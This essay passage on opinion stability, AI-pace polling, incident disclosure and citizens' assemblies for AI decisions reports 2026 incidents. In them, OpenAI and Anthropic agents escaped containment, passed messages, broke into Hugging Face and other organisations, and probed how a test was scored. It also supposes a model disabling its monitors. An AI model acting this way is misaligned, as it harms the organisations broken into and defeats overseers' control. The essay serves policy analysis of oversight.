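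Converse found that people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the second answers should have predicted the third better. He concluded that the public consisted mostly of people with fixed opinions and people who answered at random. This model almost perfectly fitted the answers on whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business. It fitted less well on other issues, where some people had really changed their minds.

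The model gives a rough estimate of how many people have opinions at all. If a share s of the public has fixed opinions and everyone else tosses a coin, then a share s + (1 − s)/2 will take the same side twice. If that share is 65%, s is 30%. Asking a third time helps only a little in telling the two groups apart, because a quarter of the coin-tossers would still give the same answer every time.

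Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, instead blamed inconsistent answers on vague questions. Someone with a settled but moderate view might agree with a vague statement one year and disagree with it two years later, because neither answer fits. Once Achen allowed for this vagueness, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, also found much steadier opinions when they averaged each person's answers to several questions on the same subject, so that random errors cancelled out.

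More recent work favours Converse. *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) looked at 475 Americans who answered four economic questions in both 1972 and 1976. People who knew in both years which presidential candidate stood further left on all four issues had very stable views, with a correlation of 0.88 between their two sets of answers (1 would be a perfect match). Among people who got all four wrong, the correlation was only 0.36, even after averaging their answers. The paper estimates that 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Most of those people know their party's position and agree with it. A voter asked about log-perplexity would have no familiar party position to learn.

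### Why the total can be steadier than the people

Public opinion as a whole moves much less than individual people's answers do. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) examined 1,128 questions that American pollsters had repeated since 1935. On 58% of them, opinion never moved by as much as 6 percentage points. When it did move, the change usually followed an event or comments by experts and commentators in the news.

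Overall poll results stay steady because random answers cancel out. Suppose 30% of people have fixed opinions on crossing a capability threshold, four-fifths of them against, and everyone else answers by tossing a coin. Every large poll will then find about 59% against (24 points from the people with opinions and 35 from the coin-tossers), although most of the people counted as against have no view.

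A lopsided result is better evidence of real opinions than an even split. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23% preferred faster progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). People answering at random would split evenly, so they could make up at most 46% of the sample (twice 23%), and at least 54% must have had some reason for their answer. But they may only have been rejecting the alternative, "rushing development and risking mistakes", which few people would choose for anything.

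Errors also don't cancel out if uninformed people lean the same way. Althaus, in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, argues that political knowledge is so unevenly spread that polls can reflect some groups' opinions more than others'. Knowledge of AI is low even among people who use it daily. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that people asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate got 48% right on average, slightly worse than chance. Daily users scored 49%, though 82% of them said they understood the basics.

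### What polls on the pace of AI agree on

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a sixth.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Who answered | What they chose | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
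| Pew | 17–23 February | US adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Stop (12%) or slow down (43%) | 55% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Stop (30%) or slow down (47%) until safety can be evaluated | 77% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

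CBS News and Quinnipiac asked about the same choice a week apart, and their results differ by 22 points. Their margins of error are 2.5 and 3.5 points, so the margin on the difference is √(2.5² + 3.5²), or about 4.3 points. The gap is about five times that, which is too large to be explained by chance alone.

The two polls found nearly the same share for slowing down, 43% and 47%. But 12% chose stopping in the CBS poll, compared with 30% in Quinnipiac's, and 37% chose the current pace, compared with 14%. Quinnipiac offered to stop or slow development "until their safety can be evaluated", which made stopping temporary and made the current pace sound like going ahead without a safety check. CBS offered simply to stop, which a respondent could take to mean permanently. CBS also asked about AI research and development in general, including work on new medicines, while Quinnipiac asked only about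 "powerful AI systems".

The survey method may account for part of the gap. Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone, and some may hesitate to give a stranger an answer that sounds reckless. YouGov's respondents are volunteers who answer online. To separate the effects of method from those of wording, a pollster would have to give each wording to a random half of the same sample.

Whether a poll offers a "don't know" option also matters. Pew offered "not sure" and 16% chose it, whereas only 1% of Fox's respondents said they didn't know. The share who thought AI was moving too quickly was similar in both polls, but 33% of Fox's respondents said the pace was about right, compared with 19% of Pew's. Perhaps people without an opinion tend to say the pace is about right when they aren't offered "not sure" as an answer.

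In all six polls, a majority thinks AI is moving too fast or wants it to slow down. Agreement is weaker among Republicans. In the CBS poll, 41% of them said companies should stop or slow down, though 54% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Thinking AI is too fast is also a milder opinion than wanting companies to slow it down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

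Support for stopping in the polls is 12%, 30% or 64%, depending on what people would be stopping and for how long. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll answered questions about superhuman AI after receiving a description of it. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette's report on the poll, shows that the 64% who wanted developers to hold off consisted of 30% who wanted nobody ever to build it and 34% who would accept it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable.

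Hardin quotes the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, as summing up the poll with "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Tegmark apparently subtracted the 5% who favoured fast, unregulated development from 100%. But in the same poll, 16% of adults favoured developing superhuman AI either as fast as possible or through normal business processes, and another 16% fell into an ambiguous group. Some respondents also contradicted themselves. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both.

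Fewer people favor stopping AI development when they are offered a middle option. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, people preferred mandatory safeguards both to a ban and to no regulation. The Institute campaigns for such safeguards, but it paired each option with the strongest objection to it. CBS News similarly interprets its own poll, in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), as showing that people want to slow AI development without stopping it.

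### Whether the summer of 2026 changed minds

Overall US opinion on AI barely changed between the spring and autumn polls, even though AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems in the months before the autumn polls. This suggests that opinion is not volatile. In March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in under a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 53% in late September. In early May, 71% of adults told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too fast, and the same share of registered voters said so in October.

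Opinion has moved more over several years. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good to society in general was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30 it rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, so a permission that young people would have tolerated in 2024 might have met strong resistance two years later.

Only a panel, which questions the same people more than once, can show whether individuals change their opinions while the totals stay steady. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,241 Americans in February or March and again in June or July. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64 on AI's effect on the country and 0.55 on building data centres nearby. Freeder and colleagues consider correlations of 0.50 to 0.60 over two years only slightly better than weak,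 and Annenberg's surveys were just four months apart. Some of the instability is probably the measurement error Achen described, since each correlation is based on a single question.

Nationally, the share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect hardly changed, from 42% in the spring to 39% in the summer. But opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, so a public vote on them in July could have gone rather differently from one in March. The second round of interviews ended on 19 July, too early to capture much of the reaction to the summer's incidents, and interviewers didn't ask about the pace of AI in either round.

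Economist/YouGov polls suggest that Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions over the summer. Around 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October, the figures were 82% and 59%, widening the gap from 5 points to 23. The October poll figures cover only registered voters, which may explain some of the change. Between the two polls, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and Democrats began to attack him for it. If voters are learning their party's position, their opinions on AI will probably become more stable, but for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous the next model is.

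### How long considered opinions last

Better information might make opinions more stable, but it could also change them. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 79% of people who scored highest on a test of knowledge about current AI said that possible human extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. The test included questions about whether AI can deceive people or resist being shut down, so people who already worried about AI may have scored higher. By contrast, people who described their own knowledge as advanced were unusually open to unrestricted development.

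Deliberative polls measure opinion as soon as the discussion ends, when the arguments are fresh. Very few researchers have checked later whether the changes lasted. The best-known follow-up concerns America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss five national issues. James Fishkin and colleagues reported in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) that about a year later, around the presidential election, participants differed from a control group in how they voted or meant to vote. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to a lasting rise in political engagement.

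A larger experiment followed in 2021, this time online with automated moderation. Fishkin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, had 962 Americans discuss climate and energy in 104 small groups and compared them with a control group of 661. Participants changed their answers significantly on 66 of 72 policy questions. On many of these, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more.

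The researchers questioned both groups again in October 2022, just before the congressional elections. Among people who called climate change the most important issue, deliberators were about 10% more likely than the controls to want a Democratic Congress. Among people who thought it unimportant, deliberators were 23% less likely to want one. Deliberation seems to have led people to vote in line with their own view of the issue, rather than moving them towards one party. The two groups showed no such difference on crime or threats to democracy, which the discussions had not covered.

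Fishkin and colleagues explain the result by a chain of effects in which deliberation made people more knowledgeable and more worried about the climate, and this made the issue weigh more in their vote a year later. Their statistical method assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both ends of the chain. That is a strong assumption, because someone already becoming more interested in politics would probably learn more and also care more about the climate. The study also relied on participants' own reports of what had mattered to their vote.

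The results on voting and priorities do not show whether people kept the policy opinions they had formed. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* does not report whether the Republicans who came to support climate action in 2021 still supported it in 2022. That result matters most for consent to crossing a capability threshold, because a citizen could remain better informed and more likely to vote, yet no longer accept the risk they accepted on the last day of an assembly.

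Denmark's deliberative poll on the euro shows why it is hard to measure whether the effects of deliberation last when a real decision is near. In August 2000, 364 Danes met for a weekend to discuss joining the currency, a month before the country voted on it. Vibeke Normann Andersen and Kasper Hansen used the event to study whether deliberation makes people better citizens. But after the weekend, participants experienced the last weeks of a fierce campaign and then learned that 53% of voters had rejected the euro. Any opinions they reported after that would reflect the campaign and the result as well as any lasting effects of the weekend.

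If opinions drift back after deliberation, the reason matters. People may have forgotten what they learned, in which case the opinion they held just after deliberating was better informed. Or they may have gone along with a friendly group, then gone back to their own views at home. Organisers could tell these apart by repeating both the factual and the policy questions after a year. If people still knew the facts but had returned to their old opinions, forgetting would be a poor explanation.

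### Supermajorities, second votes and expiry dates

A supermajority requirement protects a decision against ordinary changes in opinion. Of the significant changes that Page and Shapiro found, 44% were smaller than 10 points and only 13% reached 20. Two-thirds support would have to fall by about 17 points before the majority disappeared, so the majority would probably survive most such changes. The requirement gives much less protection against differences in question wording. The 22-point gap between the Quinnipiac and CBS polls is larger than at least 87% of those historical changes, and under a two-thirds rule a slowdown would have passed with one wording and failed with the other.

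Another safeguard is to require two separate votes. In Nevada, a constitutional amendment proposed by petition must pass at two consecutive general elections. In 2022 about 53% of voters approved an amendment to introduce open primaries and ranked-choice voting, but in 2024 about 53% rejected it.

Suppose support for crossing a threshold averages 47% but varies from month to month, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A single vote would then pass about 23% of the time, even though most people usually oppose the crossing. Requiring two votes, far enough apart for the swings to be unrelated, would reduce that to about 5%. But a crossing with average support of 53% would then pass only 60% of the time, instead of 77% with one vote. That drawback seems acceptable if going ahead needs more authorisation than waiting, but it would be harder to justify if waiting led to many deaths.

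Expiry dates let people act on a change of mind after the vote. If Company C's permission to use Model M ends after six months, people who have turned against it need only vote against renewal. Use has to stop by default, because otherwise politicians can extend the permission without asking voters, as Swiss politicians did with the country's moratorium on genetically modified crops. Renewal votes also let people use what they have learned since the last vote, though voters who face one every six months may soon stop studying the question.

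An expiry date on consent cannot help once thieves have copied the model or the company has used it to build a successor. Medicine sometimes requires a delay before irreversible steps. After scandals over doctors sterilising poor women without proper consent, the US government wrote rules in 1978 for the sterilisations it funded. With narrow exceptions, patients had to wait at least 30 days after signing, and their consent lapsed after 180 days. A public could likewise require a delay between a yes vote and the crossing, with a second vote if enough people asked for one, and let the permission lapse if the developer had not used it in time.

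A more basic objection is that opinions this unstable cannot authorise anything. Achen wrote that if voters lack meaningful views, "democratic theory loses its starting point". Ingham (2013) describes a broader version by the political scientist William Riker, which applies even if everyone has firm and rational opinions. Suppose a third of voters prefer stopping to slowing down, and slowing down to carrying on. Another third prefer slowing down, then carrying on, then stopping. The last third want to carry on, but would rather stop than slow down and lose the race anyway. Two-thirds then prefer stopping to slowing down, two-thirds prefer slowing down to carrying on, and two-thirds prefer carrying on to stopping, so whichever option the government chooses, a majority would prefer a different one.

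Majority preferences on the pace of AI probably do not cycle like this. If most people prefer options closer to their own first choice, slowing down beats every other option in both the CBS and the Quinnipiac polls, even though their results differ. The public's general preference on pace is therefore clear enough to guide a government, but its view of a particular model under particular safeguards is much less clear, because hardly anyone has had a reason to form one.

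Unstable opinion doesn't invalidate elections, because an election settles who governs on a given date, whatever voters think a month later. Althaus makes a similar distinction between a collective decision, which is binding, and a collective preference, which a poll only estimates. A vote on a capability threshold could also be binding, but if the crossing were irreversible, no later vote could undo the choice of a majority that existed only on polling day.

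## What developers know and the public does not

Voters can decide only on the facts they have. If a country had voted on 1 July 2026 on whether OpenAI could train more capable agents, voters would not have known that the company's agents had been reaching the internet and leaving one another messages since May. Ten days later, those agents broke into Hugging Face.

A disclosure law can make developers share what they know. If the information is too dangerous to publish, a small trusted panel could see it on the public's behalf. But nobody yet knows some of what voters would like to know about the next model, and experts disagree about how dangerous it will be.

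### How late the public heard in 2026

| What happened | When | Company noticed | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in training reached the internet and exchanged messages | From May | Late May | August |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19–20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
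| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August | After 31 August |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that one internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know what those signs meant. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so the next day, about eight weeks after the first signs.

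The facts then came out in stages. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the most capable model involved "pre-release". A week later it added that the model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release, and that its agents had also used four accounts on other services. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman had dodged journalists' questions in the meantime. Calcalist recounts that Reuters learned of further containment failures from unnamed sources. The full technical report came out on 26 August.

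Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins. The two victims it could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins, so without OpenAI's disclosure these cases might never have come to light. The search missed a fourth case, from January. When Anthropic reported that one, it also corrected its first account, which had attributed the incidents mainly to operational mistakes. It now thinks that its models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Someone who had voted in early August would have relied on the first account.

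Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 actions that Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken against real people and organisations during the institute's July tests. MacCarthy and Beier's *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (2026) cites a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of these incidents are probably minor, but the public can't check this.

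California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He said the company had not given detailed information on dozens of other incidents (Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that every major developer faces it (Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). Both may be right, since OpenAI published far more than the law required but also decided what to publish and when.

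### Duties to publish and report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The text of the law, which AGORA reproduces, covers four kinds:

- theft of a model, or tampering with it, that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
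- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover it, which Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls a mistake (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those that result in harm, according to a California Assembly bill analysis. This spares companies from reporting every glitch, but it also leaves out near misses, which a public deciding on the next step would particularly want to know about. In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

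Voters might never learn of an incident, even one that developers must report. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the reports are exempt from public records law. From 2027 the office will give the legislature and governor a yearly summary without company names. Officials may pass individual reports to legislators, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not mention citizens' assemblies. Developers must publish a report on a new model by the time they release it, but not on a model they use only internally. The largest developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

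The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which makes the published frameworks more credible. But the advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. LaRoche (2026) writes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws do not specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence developers must keep. The heaviest duties also apply to very few companies. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only developer publicly known to meet the law's tests of computing power and revenue, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

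The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required developers to report an incident like the Hugging Face attack, though they may not have to report future ones. The Act's code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of it. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, so the Act, like SB 53, mainly informs officials. That would be enough for consent only if officials had to tell the public the important facts before a vote.

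### Evaluators and employees on the inside

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators who would examine how the company trains models, report incidents and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Altman made the same pledge within hours.

An investigation at OpenAI that summer gives some idea of what such access can achieve. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they took no payment. They concentrated on one week in July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's investigation. OpenAI could remove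 any non-public information except the basic terms of the visit, and it commented on emphasis and tone.

The visit still corrected the public account. OpenAI had first said that its agents were trying to get the answers to a test, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The investigators could not examine what OpenAI knew in May or why it did not act. Voters would need those facts to judge whether to trust the company with a more capable model. Anthropic has since agreed to wider terms with METR. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

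Voters, like rivals, have reason to share Landemore and Tang's doubt about evaluators the companies bring in, even if every evaluator is honest. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a motive to be tactful. If the company wrote the threshold, the evaluator can confirm only that the company followed its own rule, which may be too lax.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report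 falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their emissions. By refusing payment, METR removes one of the pressures on an auditor, but OpenAI and Anthropic still decided whom to let in.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors answer to a public authority, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Amodei wants governments to require other companies to accept evaluators. For a public vote, a government would also need to choose the evaluators, fund them through a levy on developers and let them publish without the company's approval.

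Employees know more than any visitor. SB 53 protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, including a false statement by their company. If a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, and only if the danger could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who saw agents swapping messages in late May would have struggled to show that the danger was that serious. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

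The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in that much within 11 minutes. The employee can also sue, which is probably the stronger deterrent. But protected reports go to managers or officials, not to the press, so voters would hear of them only if someone else made them public.

### Facts too dangerous to publish

Some details need to stay secret for only a few days. After OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a program called Artifactory, OpenAI told the program's maker and waited a week before naming the program in public. Voters did not need the name, as long as they knew that agents had escaped. Other details, such as how to make a pathogen, stay dangerous for much longer.

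Specialists do not always agree on what is too dangerous to publish. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two teams to leave out details of how they had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Three months later it reviewed revised papers and supported full publication, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. If a developer alone decides what is too dangerous to publish, it can also withhold information because it is embarrassing.

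A lay panel could see developers' secret material on the public's behalf. A federal grand jury in the United States consists of 16 to 23 ordinary people who meet in secret and can compel witnesses to testify and companies to hand over documents. American trial jurors can hear classified evidence without a security clearance. A panel with similar powers could demand a developer's full incident records. But prosecutors choose most of what grand jurors hear and nearly always get the indictment they want, so a panel would need its own lawyers and technical staff. It still could not compel a foreign company to appear.

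Alternatively, a few people with security clearance could study the material and advise the assembly. When evidence is secret in British courts, a cleared lawyer called a special advocate argues for the person who may not see it. In a 2009 case about a terrorism suspect known as AF, the House of Lords held that the suspect must still learn enough about the allegations to answer them. A cleared panel could likewise give voters the gist, for example that Model M gave expert-level help with two of the five steps in making a pathogen, without naming the steps.

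The panel should also report whether anything it withheld would weaken its conclusions. Wijk and colleagues put a short statement of this kind at the top of their report. Voters would still have to trust the panel. That seems tolerable for technical details, but not for the size of the danger, which is what voters are being asked to accept.

### When the experts disagree

A panel cannot learn from a developer what the developer has not found out. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning that its models would behave as they did, and nobody at the company knew about the January break-in until August. Even if Anthropic had published everything it knew in the spring, the public would not have learned about the break-in.

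METR accepts that a full inquiry into the causes of an incident could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts from narrower inquiries first (The Decoder). Organisers of a vote would have to decide whether to wait for the full inquiry.

Experts disagree most about the long-term risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%, while other well-informed people think it is close to zero. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical study each other's arguments for weeks. The worried group's median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both groups expected that even the most useful evidence likely to arrive by 2030 would close only a small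 part of the gap. These estimates predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed either group's views. But the two groups had access to the same arguments and still differed by a factor of more than 150, so better disclosure alone would not resolve their disagreement.

Voters can combine the two groups' estimates without deciding which group is right. Someone who gives both estimates equal weight arrives at a risk of about 10%. Someone who gives the worried group only a tenth of the weight gets 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12%, or about 2.1%. A voter willing to accept at most a 1% risk could vote yes only if they gave the worried group less than about 4% of the weight. These estimates cover all AI up to 2100, and a single crossing would carry only part of the risk. The same calculation would work for one crossing, and voters would still have to judge how sure they can be that the worried experts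 are wrong.

### What lay people make of a technical dispute

People learn facts from mini-publics and their reports, as the Oregon experiments showed. Judging between two experts who both know the facts is harder. In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel tested how people judge experts, using a video of a mock trial about whether a chemical had made someone ill. They varied the expert's credentials and the difficulty of the language. People found the more distinguished expert more persuasive when the testimony was complex, but credentials made little difference when it was simple. People seem to defer to experts mainly when they can't follow the testimony, so plain language helps a panel to judge independently as well as to understand.

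Deference to witnesses matters for AI because many of the most distinguished witnesses work for the developers. Deference has limits, though, as participants in the 2008 US forum showed when they developed doubts about human enhancement.

Mini-publics nearly always give every member the same briefing, so the best evidence on how briefings affect opinion comes from smaller experiments. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson gave people one of two versions of a newspaper article on campaign finance. One version stressed free speech and the other the influence of special interests. The version people read changed their opinions. The effect lasted through discussion among people who had read the same version, but disappeared in groups that included readers of both. So if a briefing on a capability threshold leaned one way, discussion might not correct it. Organisers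 could give each half of a small group a different briefing, one by experts who favour crossing the threshold and one by experts who oppose it.

In *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information* (1997), Kip Viscusi gave people two conflicting expert estimates of an environmental risk and found that they put too much weight on the higher one. An AI enthusiast could reasonably complain that a briefing with one frightening and one reassuring estimate would tilt the vote towards no. A worried expert could reply that leaning towards the higher estimate makes sense when the harm is irreversible. Organisers could reduce the distortion by showing the whole spread of expert estimates instead of just the two extremes.

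Organisers may also fear that admitting uncertainty will destroy trust in the briefing. In five experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a range around a figure reduced trust in it only slightly, while vague verbal warnings reduced it more. Those experiments used figures with narrow ranges, such as unemployment. A range as wide as 0.12% to 20% might reduce trust more, and probably should.

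The South Korean committee let each side write its own case and had experts check the numbers. For AI, someone would also need to check claims about what unreleased models can do, which requires the same access evaluators have. Experts from both camps could sign a joint statement of what they agree on, then each explain what evidence would change their minds, since the joint statement alone would leave out the main dispute.

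### How much ignorance consent can survive

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003) that no consent is ever fully informed, because every description of a treatment leaves something out. Her standard is that nobody deceives or coerces patients, and that they can find out more if they want to. By this standard, a public could consent to an unknown risk if it knew that the risk was unknown. People make such choices when they marry or emigrate, and few would call their consent invalid because they could not foresee the result.

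The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can consent to an experiment with superintelligent AI, because nobody can explain or predict what such a system would do. A patient in a drug trial may not know the odds but knows roughly what could go wrong, and the worst outcome is the patient's own death. Someone who agrees to cross a capability threshold without knowing what kinds of outcome are possible has agreed to very little in particular.

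Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, takes a position between these two in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He accepts that nobody can know all the risks of a new technology before people use it, and treats its introduction as an experiment on society. His conditions for such an experiment include starting small, being able to contain the harm and stop the experiment, and getting approval from democratic bodies. Drug trials similarly begin with low doses and few patients. By this reasoning, the amount of ignorance a public can accept would depend on how much damage a surprise could do.

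This seems the most convincing answer for capability thresholds. A public could give informed consent to Company C's six-month use of Model M without knowing whether the model will attempt sabotage, if voters know how the auditors tested it, how much experts disagree, and that the company can still shut it down. The case for consent is much weaker if something unexpected could leave nobody able to stop the model. Yampolskiy's objection is then hard to answer, and better briefings would not help.

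If a developer knew that an earlier version of its model had disabled its monitors and did not tell the public, a yes vote would not be informed, however good the rest of the briefing. Not every withheld fact matters this much, but organisers could test whether one does. Suppose 68% of a large random sample support the crossing, under a rule that requires two-thirds. If support falls to 58% in a second such sample that is also told about the monitors, withholding that fact changed the result. If a fact is too dangerous to share widely, a small panel of ordinary people with security clearance could vote before and after seeing it, though a panel that small would reveal only a large shift. Organisers can test only the facts they have, so developers would have to hand over their incident records before anyone wrote the briefing.

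## How the outcome can be manipulated

Even when developers disclose all the facts, someone has to choose which ones the public reads. In 2006 Tony Blair's government consulted the British public on energy policy and then backed new nuclear power stations. Greenpeace sued, and in February 2007 a High Court judge ruled that the consultation had been unfair, partly because it told people too little about costs and misled them about nuclear waste. That September the government held a second consultation, which included one-day discussions with about 1,000 people, and Greenpeace complained about the discussions. In October 2008, nine months after ministers had approved new reactors, the market research industry's standards board agreed that some of the material was misleading or unbalanced enough to risk leading people towards a particular answer.

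Organisers of a vote on a capability threshold would need someone independent to hear complaints about the briefing before voters read it, because a ruling that came after an irreversible step would be useless.

Organisers can also slant the evidence by relying on one interested source, though this doesn't always work. In 2016 South Australia asked a jury of more than 300 residents whether the state should store other countries' nuclear waste. The forecast of large profits came mainly from one consultancy report, and two of its contributors led an association that promotes shared waste repositories. The jurors had several days and could question critics. They wrote that the forecasts rested on unsubstantiated assumptions, and two-thirds rejected the plan under any circumstances, although the state premier who set up the jury seemed to favour it.

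Faults in recruitment can be harder to notice. In early 2018 the organisers of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly discovered that an employee of their polling company had recruited seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of at random. The seven had attended only one weekend, after the assembly had finished its work on abortion, so they did not affect its recommendations on that subject, which are its best known. The employee seems to have been cutting corners, but someone who wanted to plant seven sympathisers could have used the same method.

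A sponsor such as Meta need not break any rules, because it can simply keep awkward topics off the agenda.

### Lying to get a seat

Volunteers for an assembly report their own education and opinions, and organisers use the answers to fill quotas. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on a real pool of volunteers. An assembly on climate policy has ten seats and reserves two of them for people who are less concerned about the climate, who make up 20% of the public. Only four of the 100 volunteers belong to that group. A concerned volunteer who tells the truth competes with 95 others for eight seats and has about an 8% chance of selection. If the same volunteer claims to be less concerned, they compete with four others for two seats and have a 40% chance. A volunteer who is selected this way also takes a seat meant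 for someone who is less concerned.

LEXIMIN, the algorithm that many organisers use to make the lottery fair, can reward a lie even more. Suppose a panel of ten must have five graduates and five people worried about AI. The 100 volunteers are 20 worried graduates, 20 unworried non-graduates and 60 unworried graduates. To meet both quotas, the panel needs a worried non-graduate for every unworried graduate. No worried non-graduate has volunteered, so the 60 unworried graduates have no chance of a seat. Now one of them claims to be a worried non-graduate. LEXIMIN can give the other 59 a small chance, but only on panels that include the liar, so it puts the liar on every panel. Flanigan and colleagues prove that in cases like this a group of liars can take almost half the seats.

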